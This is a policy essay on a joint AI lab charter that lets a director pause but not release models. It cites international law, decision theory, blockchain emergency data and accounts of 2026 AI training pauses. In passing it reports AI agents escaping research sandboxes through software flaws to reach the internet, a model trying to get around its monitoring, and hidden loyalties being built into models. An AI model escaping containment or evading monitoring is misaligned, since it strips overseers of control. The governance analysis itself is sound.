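International lawyers have faced a similar problem with countermeasures. If one state breaks its obligations to another, the injured state may temporarily stop honouring some of its own obligations, for example by freezing assets, to press the first state to comply. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, limited such measures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. *Countermeasures*, a chapter in a UN volume, reprints the relevant articles with the Commission's commentary.

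Under Article 49(3), states must take countermeasures "as far as possible" in a way that permits "the resumption of performance of the obligations in question". The Commission modelled this on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the law of treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must not do anything during the suspension that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force. An equivalent rule for a lab would forbid a director who pauses a run to let its checkpoints expire or give away the processors it needs.

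The qualifier is there because some effects cannot be reversed, so the duty to choose reversible measures is "not absolute". The Commission gives the example of a duty to notify another state of some activity, where notice is worthless once the activity has taken place. A state that can choose between several lawful and effective measures should pick one that lets it resume its obligations later. The Commission adds that irreparable damage could amount to punishment, and countermeasures must never be punitive.

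Courts have done little to test reversibility as a legal requirement. In its 1997 judgment on the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dams, the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate. The court mentioned reversibility as a further condition but did not need to decide whether the diversion met it.

Article 49(3) fits the technical sense of reversibility best because it concerns whether legal obligations can resume. The commentary accepts that a countermeasure may bankrupt companies that had no individual rights in the matter. A joint lab's founders could hardly accept similar harm to their own hospitals and ministries.

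The qualifier "as far as possible" would also be risky in a charter. Read literally, it lets a director delete the weights whenever nothing milder would work, and in an emergency the director would be the one judging that. A state that misjudges the facts under Article 49 may have to answer for its own breach. A director who misjudges them can be dismissed, but dismissal would not restore a deleted model.

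Existing AI law is less useful to drafters than these articles. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies what a stop must preserve or when operation may resume.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a separate reason to prefer reversible choices, because people may learn something while they wait. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for the decision whether to develop a natural area in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). A planner who looks only at the average outcome will make irreversible choices too readily, even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. Such a planner leaves out what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option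 value, the value of still being able to act on what one learns later.

An invented example shows how it works. A lab can publish a model's weights now or test the model first. Publication is worth +200 if the model is safe, which has a probability of 90 percent, and −1,000 if it is harmful. If testing reveals for certain which it is, the lab publishes only a safe model. With *c* as the cost of delay, the two choices are worth:

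- Publish now: 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80
- Test first: 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 − *c* = 180 − *c*

Waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is less than 100. This threshold is the quasi-option value, which here equals the expected harm the lab avoids (0.1 × 1,000). If each week of delay adds 10 to the loss, the lab should wait for a nine-week test but not an eleven-week one.

The result depends on what the lab learns. Suppose the tests catch only 60 percent of harmful models and never reject a safe one. The lab would then still publish a harmful model 4 percent of the time. Waiting would be worth 140 − *c*, where *c* is the loss from the delay, so it would be better than publishing at once only if *c* were less than 60. If nobody tests anything, waiting is worth 80 − *c*, which is worse than publishing at once whenever *c* is above zero.

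Whether to wait also depends on whether the lab can withdraw the model after release. If the lab offers the model through an interface that it can close soon after trouble starts, a harmful model might do damage of 50 instead of 1,000. Releasing now is then worth 180 − 5 = 175, and waiting is better only if the delay loses less than 5 in value.

Quasi-option value gives a strong reason to stop a director from publishing weights, but a much weaker one to stop a release through an interface that the lab can close within minutes. The proposed rule forbids both. A drafter who wants to keep the ban on interface releases can argue that closing the interface doesn't undo everything, because a user who has already learned from the model how to make a pathogen will still know how.

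According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, OpenAI postponed the launch of an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, for the second time in four weeks. It wanted to run more safety tests because it could not retract the weights after releasing them. Delaying the launch still left it able to publish them after the tests.

### The stops of 2026

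Two AI companies stopped important work several times in 2026. The table shows what they had recovered by early December.

| Stop | Who decided | How long | Over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government ordered a block on foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended everyone | 19 days, 12 June to 1 July | Yes |
| OpenAI's training pause, announced in August | OpenAI | Two weeks, but until 28 August for a large frontier run | Yes, though some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |
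| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October | Yes |
| Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training | Mostly for the training; unclear for the tests |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, November to January | No |

#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The withdrawal took effect abruptly. On the evening of 12 June, a script run by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model answered just before 6.58 pm Pacific time, and at 6.59 pm the script got an error message with instructions to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

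Restoring access took longer and happened in stages. Anthropic reported that the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own services the next day, but customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

The models were intact, but customers could not recover the 19 days they had lost, and the service had changed. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported way around the safeguards in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warned business customers not to expect a simple return to normal.

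The order and the dispute over it also made it public that a bypass existed. This may not have mattered much, because Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company stood to benefit from that finding, but it named the models, so others could check it.

Anthropic's engineers could have switched the models back on at any time, but the company had no authority to end this stop by itself while the order stood. So whether an action is reversible in practice depends partly on who has the authority to reverse it. A joint lab would face the same problem if its host state issued such an order.

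#### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) places the two-week pause after the July attack on Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Inquirer's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. The company had also decided to slow work on Astra, a model it feared might be unusually good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying OpenAI told the government about the delay voluntarily.

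Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products for customers continued, so the pause largely spared outside users. OpenAI said its research suffered "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate leaves out the cost of the pause itself, including idle time and the lost lead over competitors.

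OpenAI's second pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which would put the start on Sunday 20 September. But Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI decided to pause on a Friday, hours after disclosing unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites. OpenAI may have stopped the affected run first and the rest later.

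The company used the time to learn something, as quasi-option value requires. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool whose developers have since released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

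When OpenAI resumed training, it deliberately kept internet access blocked, because restoring the earlier state exactly would also have restored the weakness. A charter should therefore require that the lab be able to return to the earlier state, without requiring it to do so.

The proposed rule could prevent a director from ordering these tests, because agents that attack a lab's own defences are doing a real task with access to its systems, which counts as deployment. The director might then order an expensive pause from which the lab learns little. The council could solve this by approving a set of such tests in advance.

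The September pause was OpenAI's second in three months, as KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and the company expects to need more. Engineers can resume training after each pause, but the lost time accumulates. By October, the two pauses had stopped some of the work for a total of 25 days.

#### Anthropic's summer halts

Less is known about Anthropic's halts in the summer. The company paused its riskier training environments and stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had temporarily suspended some tests in which models had internet access, but gave no date for resuming them.

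Pausing an evaluation protects outsiders from the model being tested, but the lab learns less about that model while the pause lasts. If the model stays in use, some of the risk remains. Moving the tests quickly to a sealed environment makes more sense than leaving them suspended, and Anthropic has since asked its evaluators to use one.

#### A delay still running

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's announcement of 30 November that the company had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision, so this latest stop was not an emergency measure. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models,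 according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The run hasn't begun, so there is no checkpoint to restore. Anthropic gives up little besides its competitive position. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up part of the loss, but by no means all of it.

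Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks, and a joint lab has no share price. The final cost is also unknown because Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety by January.

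## The argument for the limit, premise by premise

The case for the proposed limit doesn't assume that directors are unusually careless or dishonest. It has four premises:

1. One person errs, or gives in to pressure or temptation, more easily than several people deciding together.
2. A wrong release, deployment or transfer is far harder to repair than a wrong pause.
3. Protective actions lose much of their value if they have to wait for approval.
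4. Releases, deployments and transfers can usually wait for the council.

The limit reserves releases for the council because relying on one person is risky and a wrong release can do damage, but it leaves protective actions to the director because they are urgent. How much harm the limit does depends on whether releases can wait, since a limit that blocked urgently needed releases would prevent some disasters but cause others. All four premises are claims about what usually happens, and each has exceptions.

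### One person errs more easily than several

The Marquis de Condorcet gave a mathematical reason to trust groups in 1785. Suppose three judges each decide wrongly 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two judges are. The chance that a given pair errs while the third judge is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent, and there are three such pairs, for a total of 2.7 percent. Adding the 0.1 percent chance that all three err gives 2.8 percent. With five judges, the majority would be wrong 0.9 percent of the time.

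*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg 2016) points out that the result holds only for judges who are right more often than not and whose errors are uncorrelated. Errors on a council would often be correlated, because its members would read the same incident report, probably one written by the director's staff. Suppose that in 5 percent of cases the evidence itself misleads every judge, for instance because an intruder has altered the logs. Each judge still errs 10 percent of the time overall, but half of those errors now coincide. A majority of three is then wrong 5.8 percent of the time instead of 2.8 percent, and adding more judges cannot bring the figure below 5 percent. So a council gains more from members who have their own technical staff and can inspect the original records than from a few extra seats.

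A more serious problem is that the director may know more than the council. If the director errs 5 percent of the time on technical questions and each of three representatives errs 30 percent of the time, a majority of the representatives will be wrong 21.6 percent of the time. On those numbers, taking the decision away from the director looks foolish.

But the director normally proposes a release and the council then approves or refuses it, so a harmful release goes ahead only if both get it wrong. With the same error rates and independent errors, that happens about 1 percent of the time. However, the council also refuses about a fifth of the good releases, at least at first. Whether the council's review is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong release is than a wrong refusal.

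Besides making errors, the director may come under pressure. If the director alone can send the weights away, a blackmailer or a ministry in the host country needs to win over only one person, rather than the several needed if the council has to vote. Independence matters here too, because a powerful state can pressure several governments at once. The limit also reduces what an impostor can achieve. Someone who convincingly imitates the director's voice by phone might get the lab shut down for a day, but the staff would know that even the real director could not order a transfer.

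#### A leader who wants power

The director may also be the one with bad intentions. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed the help of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could do much of these people's work and so remove this check on power. They worry about AI systems loyal to a single leader, loyalties that someone hides in a system while building it, and a small group having exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

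The head of a frontier lab is unusually well placed for all of this. The proposed limit mainly addresses exclusive access, since a director could not give a model a new task or hand it to political allies without the council. It does much less against hidden loyalties, which someone could insert during ordinary training. It also does not remove the danger that a lockdown leaves the director as the only person with access.

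A director set on a coup is unlikely to respect a charter, so the rule would have to work by giving other people grounds to refuse the director's orders. An engineer ordered to copy the weights to an unfamiliar address can refuse without judging whether the emergency is real, because the director has no authority to give that order in any emergency. The lab could reinforce the rule by requiring a cryptographic key from outside the director's office for every transfer.

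Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the concern rests on predictions about what AI will be able to do. A drafter who finds those predictions far-fetched still has to consider the ordinary risks that a director will make a mistake or act under pressure.

### A wrong release is harder to repair than a wrong pause

A lab can resume a paused run but cannot recall published weights. This difference becomes more important when several people can each act alone.

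Suppose ten people at a lab can each publish a model's weights, and publishing would be a mistake. All ten want what is best for the world, but each has an independent 5 percent chance of misjudging the question. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. One person's mistake is enough to release the weights, so the chance of release is about 40 percent.

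Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of an action. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a person acts if their estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one person wrongly sees a harmful action as good, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, *p* is about 16 percent. With only four people, the chance that somebody acts is then about 50 percent.

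The historical examples that Bostrom and colleagues give are mostly actions that nobody could undo. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, and they destroyed large areas of farmland. Others could have imported rabbits but had not. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had kept it secret. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought the public needed the information to judge nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing it was a mistake.

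#### Why pauses are different

The same arithmetic applies if ten people can each pause a training run. When a harmless event looks odd, at least one of them will stop the run 40 percent of the time. The lab can accept that if it loses only an afternoon to a false alarm. Ten people are also less likely than one to overlook a real danger. If each person misses a danger 30 percent of the time and they watch independently, the first three will all miss it only 2.7 percent of the time.

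Repeated false alarms can still waste a lot of work, even when each stop is reversible. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse persists in a milder form when people can undo an action, because they waste resources undoing it and may end up in a tug-of-war. For example, one shift leader could stop a run every evening and another could restart it every morning. This supports having a separate rule for restarts, but not requiring a council vote for every stop.

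#### Why the curse doesn't strictly apply to a director

A lab has only one director, so *N* is 1 and the chance of a wrong action is that person's error rate, 5 percent in the example. Bostrom and colleagues suggest giving the decision to a single person as one way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Under one such rule, only the tallest member of the group may act. In their model this does nearly as well as far more complicated methods, though it doesn't correct the tallest person's own errors and biases. An argument against letting the director release models alone therefore has to rest on the risk of trusting one person, which the curse does not establish.

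The unilateralist's curse returns if the charter lets deputies use the director's powers at night or during holidays. It also returns if several labs have similar models and each director can publish alone, because the most optimistic director then decides for all of them. A single director who makes ten separate decisions, each with a 5 percent chance of error, has about a 40 percent chance of making at least one mistake. This is ordinary accumulated risk rather than the curse, but a drafter still has to plan for it, since a charter should outlast many emergencies.

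Some people doubt that the curse is a reason for restraint. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, argues that acting without everyone's consent has a good record. It cites Bostrom and colleagues, who admit that history does not clearly favour their advice to conform. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. But they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may have made people too obedient in the past.

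The reply has some merit, but it doesn't apply well to a joint lab. Unlike Ellsberg, who was defying an institution, a director gives orders on behalf of one and uses its machines and staff to carry them out. Limiting the director's powers does not stop an employee from exposing wrongdoing.

#### When inaction is irreversible too

The best objection to the premise is that waiting can also do permanent damage. A patient may die while a useful model is kept behind a firewall, and a runaway system that spreads for two more days may be beyond anyone's control by the time the council has voted.

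A simple comparison shows how harmful waiting must be to justify acting alone. Suppose a director is wrong 10 percent of the time when judging that a release is right, and the council, given time, always reaches the right answer. Let *L* be the harm from a wrong release and *D* the harm from delaying a good one until the council votes. The average harm is 0.1 × *L* from acting alone and 0.9 × *D* from waiting, so the director should act alone only if *L* is less than nine times *D*.

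Assuming a perfect council is unrealistic and favours the limit over acting alone. But a director deciding in the middle of the night with incomplete information may well be wrong more than 10 percent of the time. At an error rate of 25 percent, acting alone would be better only if *L* were less than three times *D*.

The premise is quite strong for published weights. Nobody can put an upper bound on *L*, and *D* covers only the days until a vote, since the council can still approve the release afterwards. The premise is weakest for a short internal deployment that staff can switch off again, such as an AI system that defends the lab during a breach, because *L* may be small and *D* large.

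### Protective actions lose value while they wait

The best numbers on how fast different authorities stop an attack come from digital finance. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement. Programs called protocols run on it and let people lend, trade or store digital money. Someone who finds a flaw in a protocol can empty it quickly, so many protocols have emergency switches.

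Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. After they excluded cases that no emergency switch could have prevented, such as the collapse of the exchange FTX, 601 incidents remained, with losses of $9.6 billion. Somebody used an emergency mechanism in 130 of them. Elem and Talmon could verify the timing, actor, breadth and outcome of 52 interventions.

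They sorted these 52 by who had the authority to act. A signer set is a fixed group of people who hold cryptographic keys, and a mechanism may require one key or several. A delegated body is a committee with limited emergency powers, while a governance process needs a formal vote or agreement across the whole community.

| Who could act | Cases | Time to contain the attack | Average success | Money protected |
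|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer set | 38 | Median of about 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Delegated body | 9 | Median of about 60–90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Governance process | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

The times fit the premise well. The slowest authority has the highest success rate, which seems to count against the premise, but its 87.8 percent is an average over five cases, most of which did not involve stopping an attack in progress. On the Sui blockchain, for example, the operators who process transactions had already frozen $162 million of the $220 million that a thief took from the exchange Cetus, and the later vote decided what to do with the frozen money. Elem and Talmon say this group measures recovery more than containment.

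The gap between key holders and committees is harder to explain away, although nine committee cases are too few to prove much, and key holders may have dealt with attacks that were nearly over before anyone could react. The data supports only the claim that a small group acts faster, not that it gets better results. Someone who wanted to replace the director's powers with an emergency panel could reasonably cite these figures.

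But an hour may be too long for a joint lab. Thieves with a fast connection could copy the weights in less time than even the signer sets typically needed. Liqwid, a lending protocol, gave its core team a switch that needs only one signature and is meant to halt part of the market within 5 to 15 minutes. This is the closest parallel to a director acting alone, but the 5 to 15 minutes is a planned time for one type of fault rather than a measured result.

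The November 2025 attack on Balancer, a trading protocol, is closer to an experiment. The pause function had expired in some of its older pools of money, so nobody could stop the theft from them. The function still worked in newer pools, and the team used it to contain the loss.

#### Narrow and broad stops

Elem and Talmon also compared narrow interventions, which affect particular accounts or one function, with broad ones, which halt a whole protocol or blockchain. Narrow interventions had a median success of 25.8 percent and a median time of 90 minutes, compared with 10.0 percent and 114 minutes for broad ones. Average success was much closer, at 43.5 percent for narrow interventions and 40.4 percent for broad ones, and results varied greatly from case to case.

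So a director who pauses one training run or cuts off one account need not expect worse results than one who closes the whole lab. But this doesn't show that narrow orders work better, because people may choose a narrow stop when they already understand the attack and a broad one when they are desperate. Elem and Talmon also had no direct measure of the harm to bystanders, so they used the breadth of an intervention instead.

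A narrow stop can also fail. In the same month as the Balancer attack, Sonic Labs froze suspected attackers' accounts within two hours, but 78.5 percent of the funds were lost anyway. The freeze blocked direct transfers, but the attacker could still sign a permission that let another account move the money. OpenAI's agents got around their lack of an internet connection in a similar way.

#### What the power costs when nobody uses it

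Elem and Talmon put the trade-off into a formula. For each possible design, the expected cost is

*C* + Σ *P*(*h*) × (*T* × *R*(*h*) + *B*).

*C* is the ongoing downside of giving someone special power, and *P*(*h*) is the probability of an incident of type *h*. *T* is the time the design needs to contain the incident, *R*(*h*) is the damage per unit of time, and *B* is the disruption from the emergency action itself. *T* is 144 times as large for a three-day vote as for a half-hour signature.

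*C* accrues even in years without an incident, because users trust a protocol less if somebody could override it. The member states of a joint lab would probably also have less trust in a director who could send the model abroad at short notice. They would more easily accept a director who could only stop things, so the limit may lower *C* while keeping *T* short for the actions where time matters most. Elem and Talmon advise treating the costs in their formula as aids to thinking, since nobody can measure them with much confidence.

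#### How far the comparison goes

Stolen digital money stays on a public record, and operators can sometimes freeze it days later. A lab cannot freeze stolen weights this way, so the blockchain figures probably understate the value of speed in a theft. The figures are also little help in judging the risk of false alarms, because Elem and Talmon started from exploits that had happened, while a lab would often have to act on a strange reading that could turn out to be nothing.

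Authority to act fast is also useless if nobody notices the attack. The $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 went unnoticed for six days, so it would have made little difference whether the response required one signature or a vote.

Fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80 percent of total losses. A founder of a joint lab would care mainly about rare catastrophes, and 52 interventions, most of them small, are weak evidence of how anyone would handle one.

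### Emergency power should restore the existing order

Constitutional lawyers have long debated what a leader may do in a crisis. Their traditional answer supports the distinction between stopping and releasing, but on grounds of legitimacy rather than speed.

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied how democracies from Weimar Germany to the United States had governed in emergencies, with the Roman dictatorship as his starting point. Rome's consuls could name a dictator for at most six months to deal with a particular danger. Rossiter thought every democracy needs something similar to survive, but he also set out eleven criteria for judging such a government. They include a quick return to normal after the crisis and a requirement that its measures not be permanent. In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale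 Pasquino call this kind of emergency power conservative because its purpose is to remove the threat and restore the previous legal order.

Pausing and isolating fit this description. When the director lifts the order, the council has lost some time, but it has roughly the same choices as before and has learned something in the meantime. Economists would call part of that benefit quasi-option value. If the director instead published the model's weights, the council could still debate the release afterward but could not undo it.

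The proposed rule breaks one of Rossiter's criteria. He wanted the person who declares an emergency to be different from the person who then holds emergency power, as in Rome, where the consuls named another man dictator. The director of a joint lab would do both. This is hard to avoid when there are only minutes to act, and it is tolerable mainly because the powers are so narrow. If the director could also release or transfer models, one person could declare an emergency and then give the technology away.

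Not everyone accepts that emergency powers should only restore the old order. Chachko and Linos (2024) describe restoration as the existing framework and offer a theory that allows transformative action. A crisis can reveal that the old order was part of the problem, in which case it makes little sense to rebuild it exactly.

This is a good reason to allow lasting reforms during or after an emergency, but a weaker reason to let the director order them alone. A president who transforms policy in a crisis has usually won an election and will face the voters or parliament again. The council appoints the director of a joint lab, who has no public mandate of their own, so if an emergency calls for the lab to change course, the governments that own it should decide.

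### Releases can usually wait

A lab spends months training and testing a model, so delaying its release by a few more days rarely matters much. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in 2025, and Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in 2026. Both faced commercial competition and had more reason to hurry than a publicly funded lab would. However, these examples only include companies that chose to wait, probably because they could tolerate the delay.

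More generally, a protective action often creates the time the council needs. After the theft from Cetus, the operators of the Sui blockchain refused to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses. This held the money in place, so Cetus could ask for a vote on taking it back. The Sui Foundation abstained to stay neutral, and 90.9 percent of the voting power was cast in favor. The recovered funds then went to an account that required signatures from four of six holders.

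Gnosis Chain's community was even slower, taking about 30 days to approve and carry out a blockchain change that recovered $9.4 million. The money was still there because someone had frozen it in November. Both communities split the work much as the proposed rule does. A few people quickly stopped the assets from moving, and a larger group took more time to decide who should get them.

Holding everything in place works only if the lab can control the source of the danger. A lab can isolate its own model, but it cannot pause someone else's system. An intruder who is already inside may also keep moving after the lab has blocked every entry point it knows about. These situations are less common than an ordinary scare during training, but they could be the worst.

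#### A slow council

*The Bound Executive* (2021) uses evidence from countries' responses to the 2020 pandemic to question the common belief that checks on an executive more or less disappear in a crisis because only the executive has the speed and information to act. The comparison supports the limit only up to a point, because a pandemic lasts for months and gives a parliament time to meet, while an intruder may need less than an hour.

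The proposed rule already takes account of this by letting the director stop things at once. The council's speed matters only for releases, deployments and transfers, and the founders can shorten that wait by allowing remote votes, setting a deadline of a day or two, and giving deputies instructions in advance. If the council met only once a quarter and could not hold extraordinary sessions, the premise would be false for almost any urgent release. Founders who want the limit therefore have to give the council a way to decide fast.

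#### A council under one state's control

One member state might use the council to block a release that the others urgently need. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides, and they give the UN Security Council as an example. Suppose a lab has seven member states, each with a veto, and each opposes a good release 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one state will block a good release in 52 percent of cases.

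Majority voting reduces this problem, although a large shareholder may still be able to block decisions. Under Forethought's design, for example, the United States could block any decision that needs two-thirds of the votes. A wrongful refusal is at least easier to repair than a wrongful release, since the council can change its mind the following week.

A dominant state might also push through a release that the others fear. The limit wouldn't prevent that, because it binds only the director. But letting the director release models alone would increase the risk. A state that controls the council can probably also influence the director, whom the council appoints and can dismiss, so it would gain a second way to have the model released. The danger of capture is therefore a good reason to debate the voting rules rather than drop the limit.

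#### A list that cannot foresee every crisis

Any list of seven actions will miss something. A charter that governments sign in 2027 may still be in force in 2035, when the lab runs systems that nobody foresaw at the signing. Rossiter warned that a government cannot survive if it rules out extraordinary power in every circumstance. His warning also applies to a lab's founders, who might find that their own rule forbids the only action that would help.

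The list fails mildly if it omits a harmless protective step, such as cutting the electricity to a building. The two conditions behind the list can still permit that step, provided the charter lets the director rely on them. The failure is more serious if a crisis requires a deployment or a transfer that cannot wait. Drafters can write an exception for such cases, but an exception creates its own dangers.

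Katz and McCubbins argue in *Constitutions of Exception* that clauses allowing leaders to suspend a constitution legally threaten democratic stability. Many of those clauses interrupt elections or bring the military into government, so they are far more drastic than anything a lab would need. But a lab rule that allowed otherwise forbidden powers in an emergency would create the same incentive, because anyone who wanted those powers would have a reason to find an emergency.

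Even if the limit has no exceptions, a director who faces an unforeseen emergency can still stop the lab's own systems and call the council. We can't tell from the general argument how often that would be too little, because it depends on the particular emergencies.

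## Who may extend or end a pause, and how pausing can be misused

A director who has stopped a training run and called the council still needs a way to restart it. The proposed rule lets the director order the stop alone but doesn't say who may lift it. How much power the rule gives the director depends on how a charter settles that question. If the director can lift a pause at will, it protects the lab only as long as the director wants it to. If a restart needs a large majority of the council, a director who dislikes a project may be able to end it by pausing it once.

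### A restart gives capability back

Restarting a paused run allows the lab to do more than it could during the pause, so it fails the direction test just as a deployment does. But the restart only restores a permission the lab had before the pause, since the council had already approved the run.

But the council gave that approval before anyone knew of the danger. A government that voted in March for a run it thought harmless may not want the same run in June, after the model has tried to get around its monitoring. If the alarm came from a faulty sensor, the approval is still valid. If staff found a real fault and repaired it, somebody has to judge the repair. If they can't repair it, the governments that own the lab should decide whether to accept the risk of continuing.

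A charter could let the director lift a pause only after a false alarm, within a day or so, and with the written agreement of someone who doesn't report to the director. The council would decide on every other restart. The director would need that agreement because having thousands of idle processors creates an obvious motive to decide that an alarm was false.

The size of the majority needed to restart a paused run also matters. Suppose seven member states have one vote each, a training run needs five votes, and the council approves one by five to two. Some months later, one of the five has become less keen on the run, but not enough to propose cancelling it. Without a pause, the run would finish. If the director pauses it and the restart also needs five votes, the run cannot resume, even though four of the seven governments still want it and the danger cited for the pause may never have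 existed. The director, who has no vote, can therefore reopen any decision that the council took by a narrow margin.

A simple majority of four would save the run, but it would also make it easier to restart a dangerous one. One compromise is to require four votes if independent reviewers find that the danger is gone or never existed, and five if they think it remains. The reviewers would then have a lot of power, and the member states would argue about who appoints them.

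### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Hastings-Woodhouse describes the steps from a halt to a restart in some detail, though for a project run by the US government alone. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could have a training run halted at once by asking a single point of contact, and nobody else would have to agree. Senior employees might take turns as the contact, and whoever was on duty would avoid interacting with the model in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

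Keeping the run halted would require support from increasingly senior people. Within the hour, the employees who asked for the halt might have to justify it to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If the threat seemed credible, the case would reach the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Unless someone resolved the matter at a lower level, the board would decide whether to extend the pause or resume training.

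Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing would not pose an intolerable risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the board decide lower-risk, reversible matters by simple majority and more consequential, potentially irreversible ones by supermajority. Her examples of decisions needing a supermajority include resuming training after a pause and deploying a newly trained model internally.

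This design makes pausing easy because the people who work with a model will probably notice trouble first and may have very little time to act. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that an employee could use a safety concern as cover for sabotage, but requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage. She also describes a stricter version in which staff could only request a pause, but reviewing the request would take time that the lab might not have.

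Giving everyone the power to stop something doesn't mean that anyone will use it. Perez describes how a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Toyota, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model, authorises anyone on its production lines to stop the line over a safety or quality problem. A lab that wanted its staff to have the same habit of stopping work would have to hold drills.

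Requiring a safety case before work resumes could make a pause very long. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that watertight safety cases for very advanced models will be possible by the time developers can train them, and she concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. In a joint lab, a director who paused an advanced run might therefore be cancelling it in practice. A charter could instead require a safety case that covers only the danger that prompted the pause, but the lab might then repair one fault and restart a model with several others. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a hasty patch can reinforce the behaviour it was supposed to remove.

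Her board would consist of technical experts who, as far as possible, rule only on technical safety. A joint lab's council consists of government representatives, most of whom couldn't judge a safety case unaided. It would make sense for an expert panel to assess the case first and send its findings to every member state before the council votes on the restart.

### A thirty-day emergency power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would restrict AI training worldwide. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would set up a technical body rather than a lab, but that body's Director-General would have an emergency power similar to the one the proposed rule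 would allow a lab director. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would appoint the Director-General and could recall them.

If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the amount of computation allowed in a training run, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would last thirty days. Keeping it longer would require the approval of the Executive Council, where each member has a veto.

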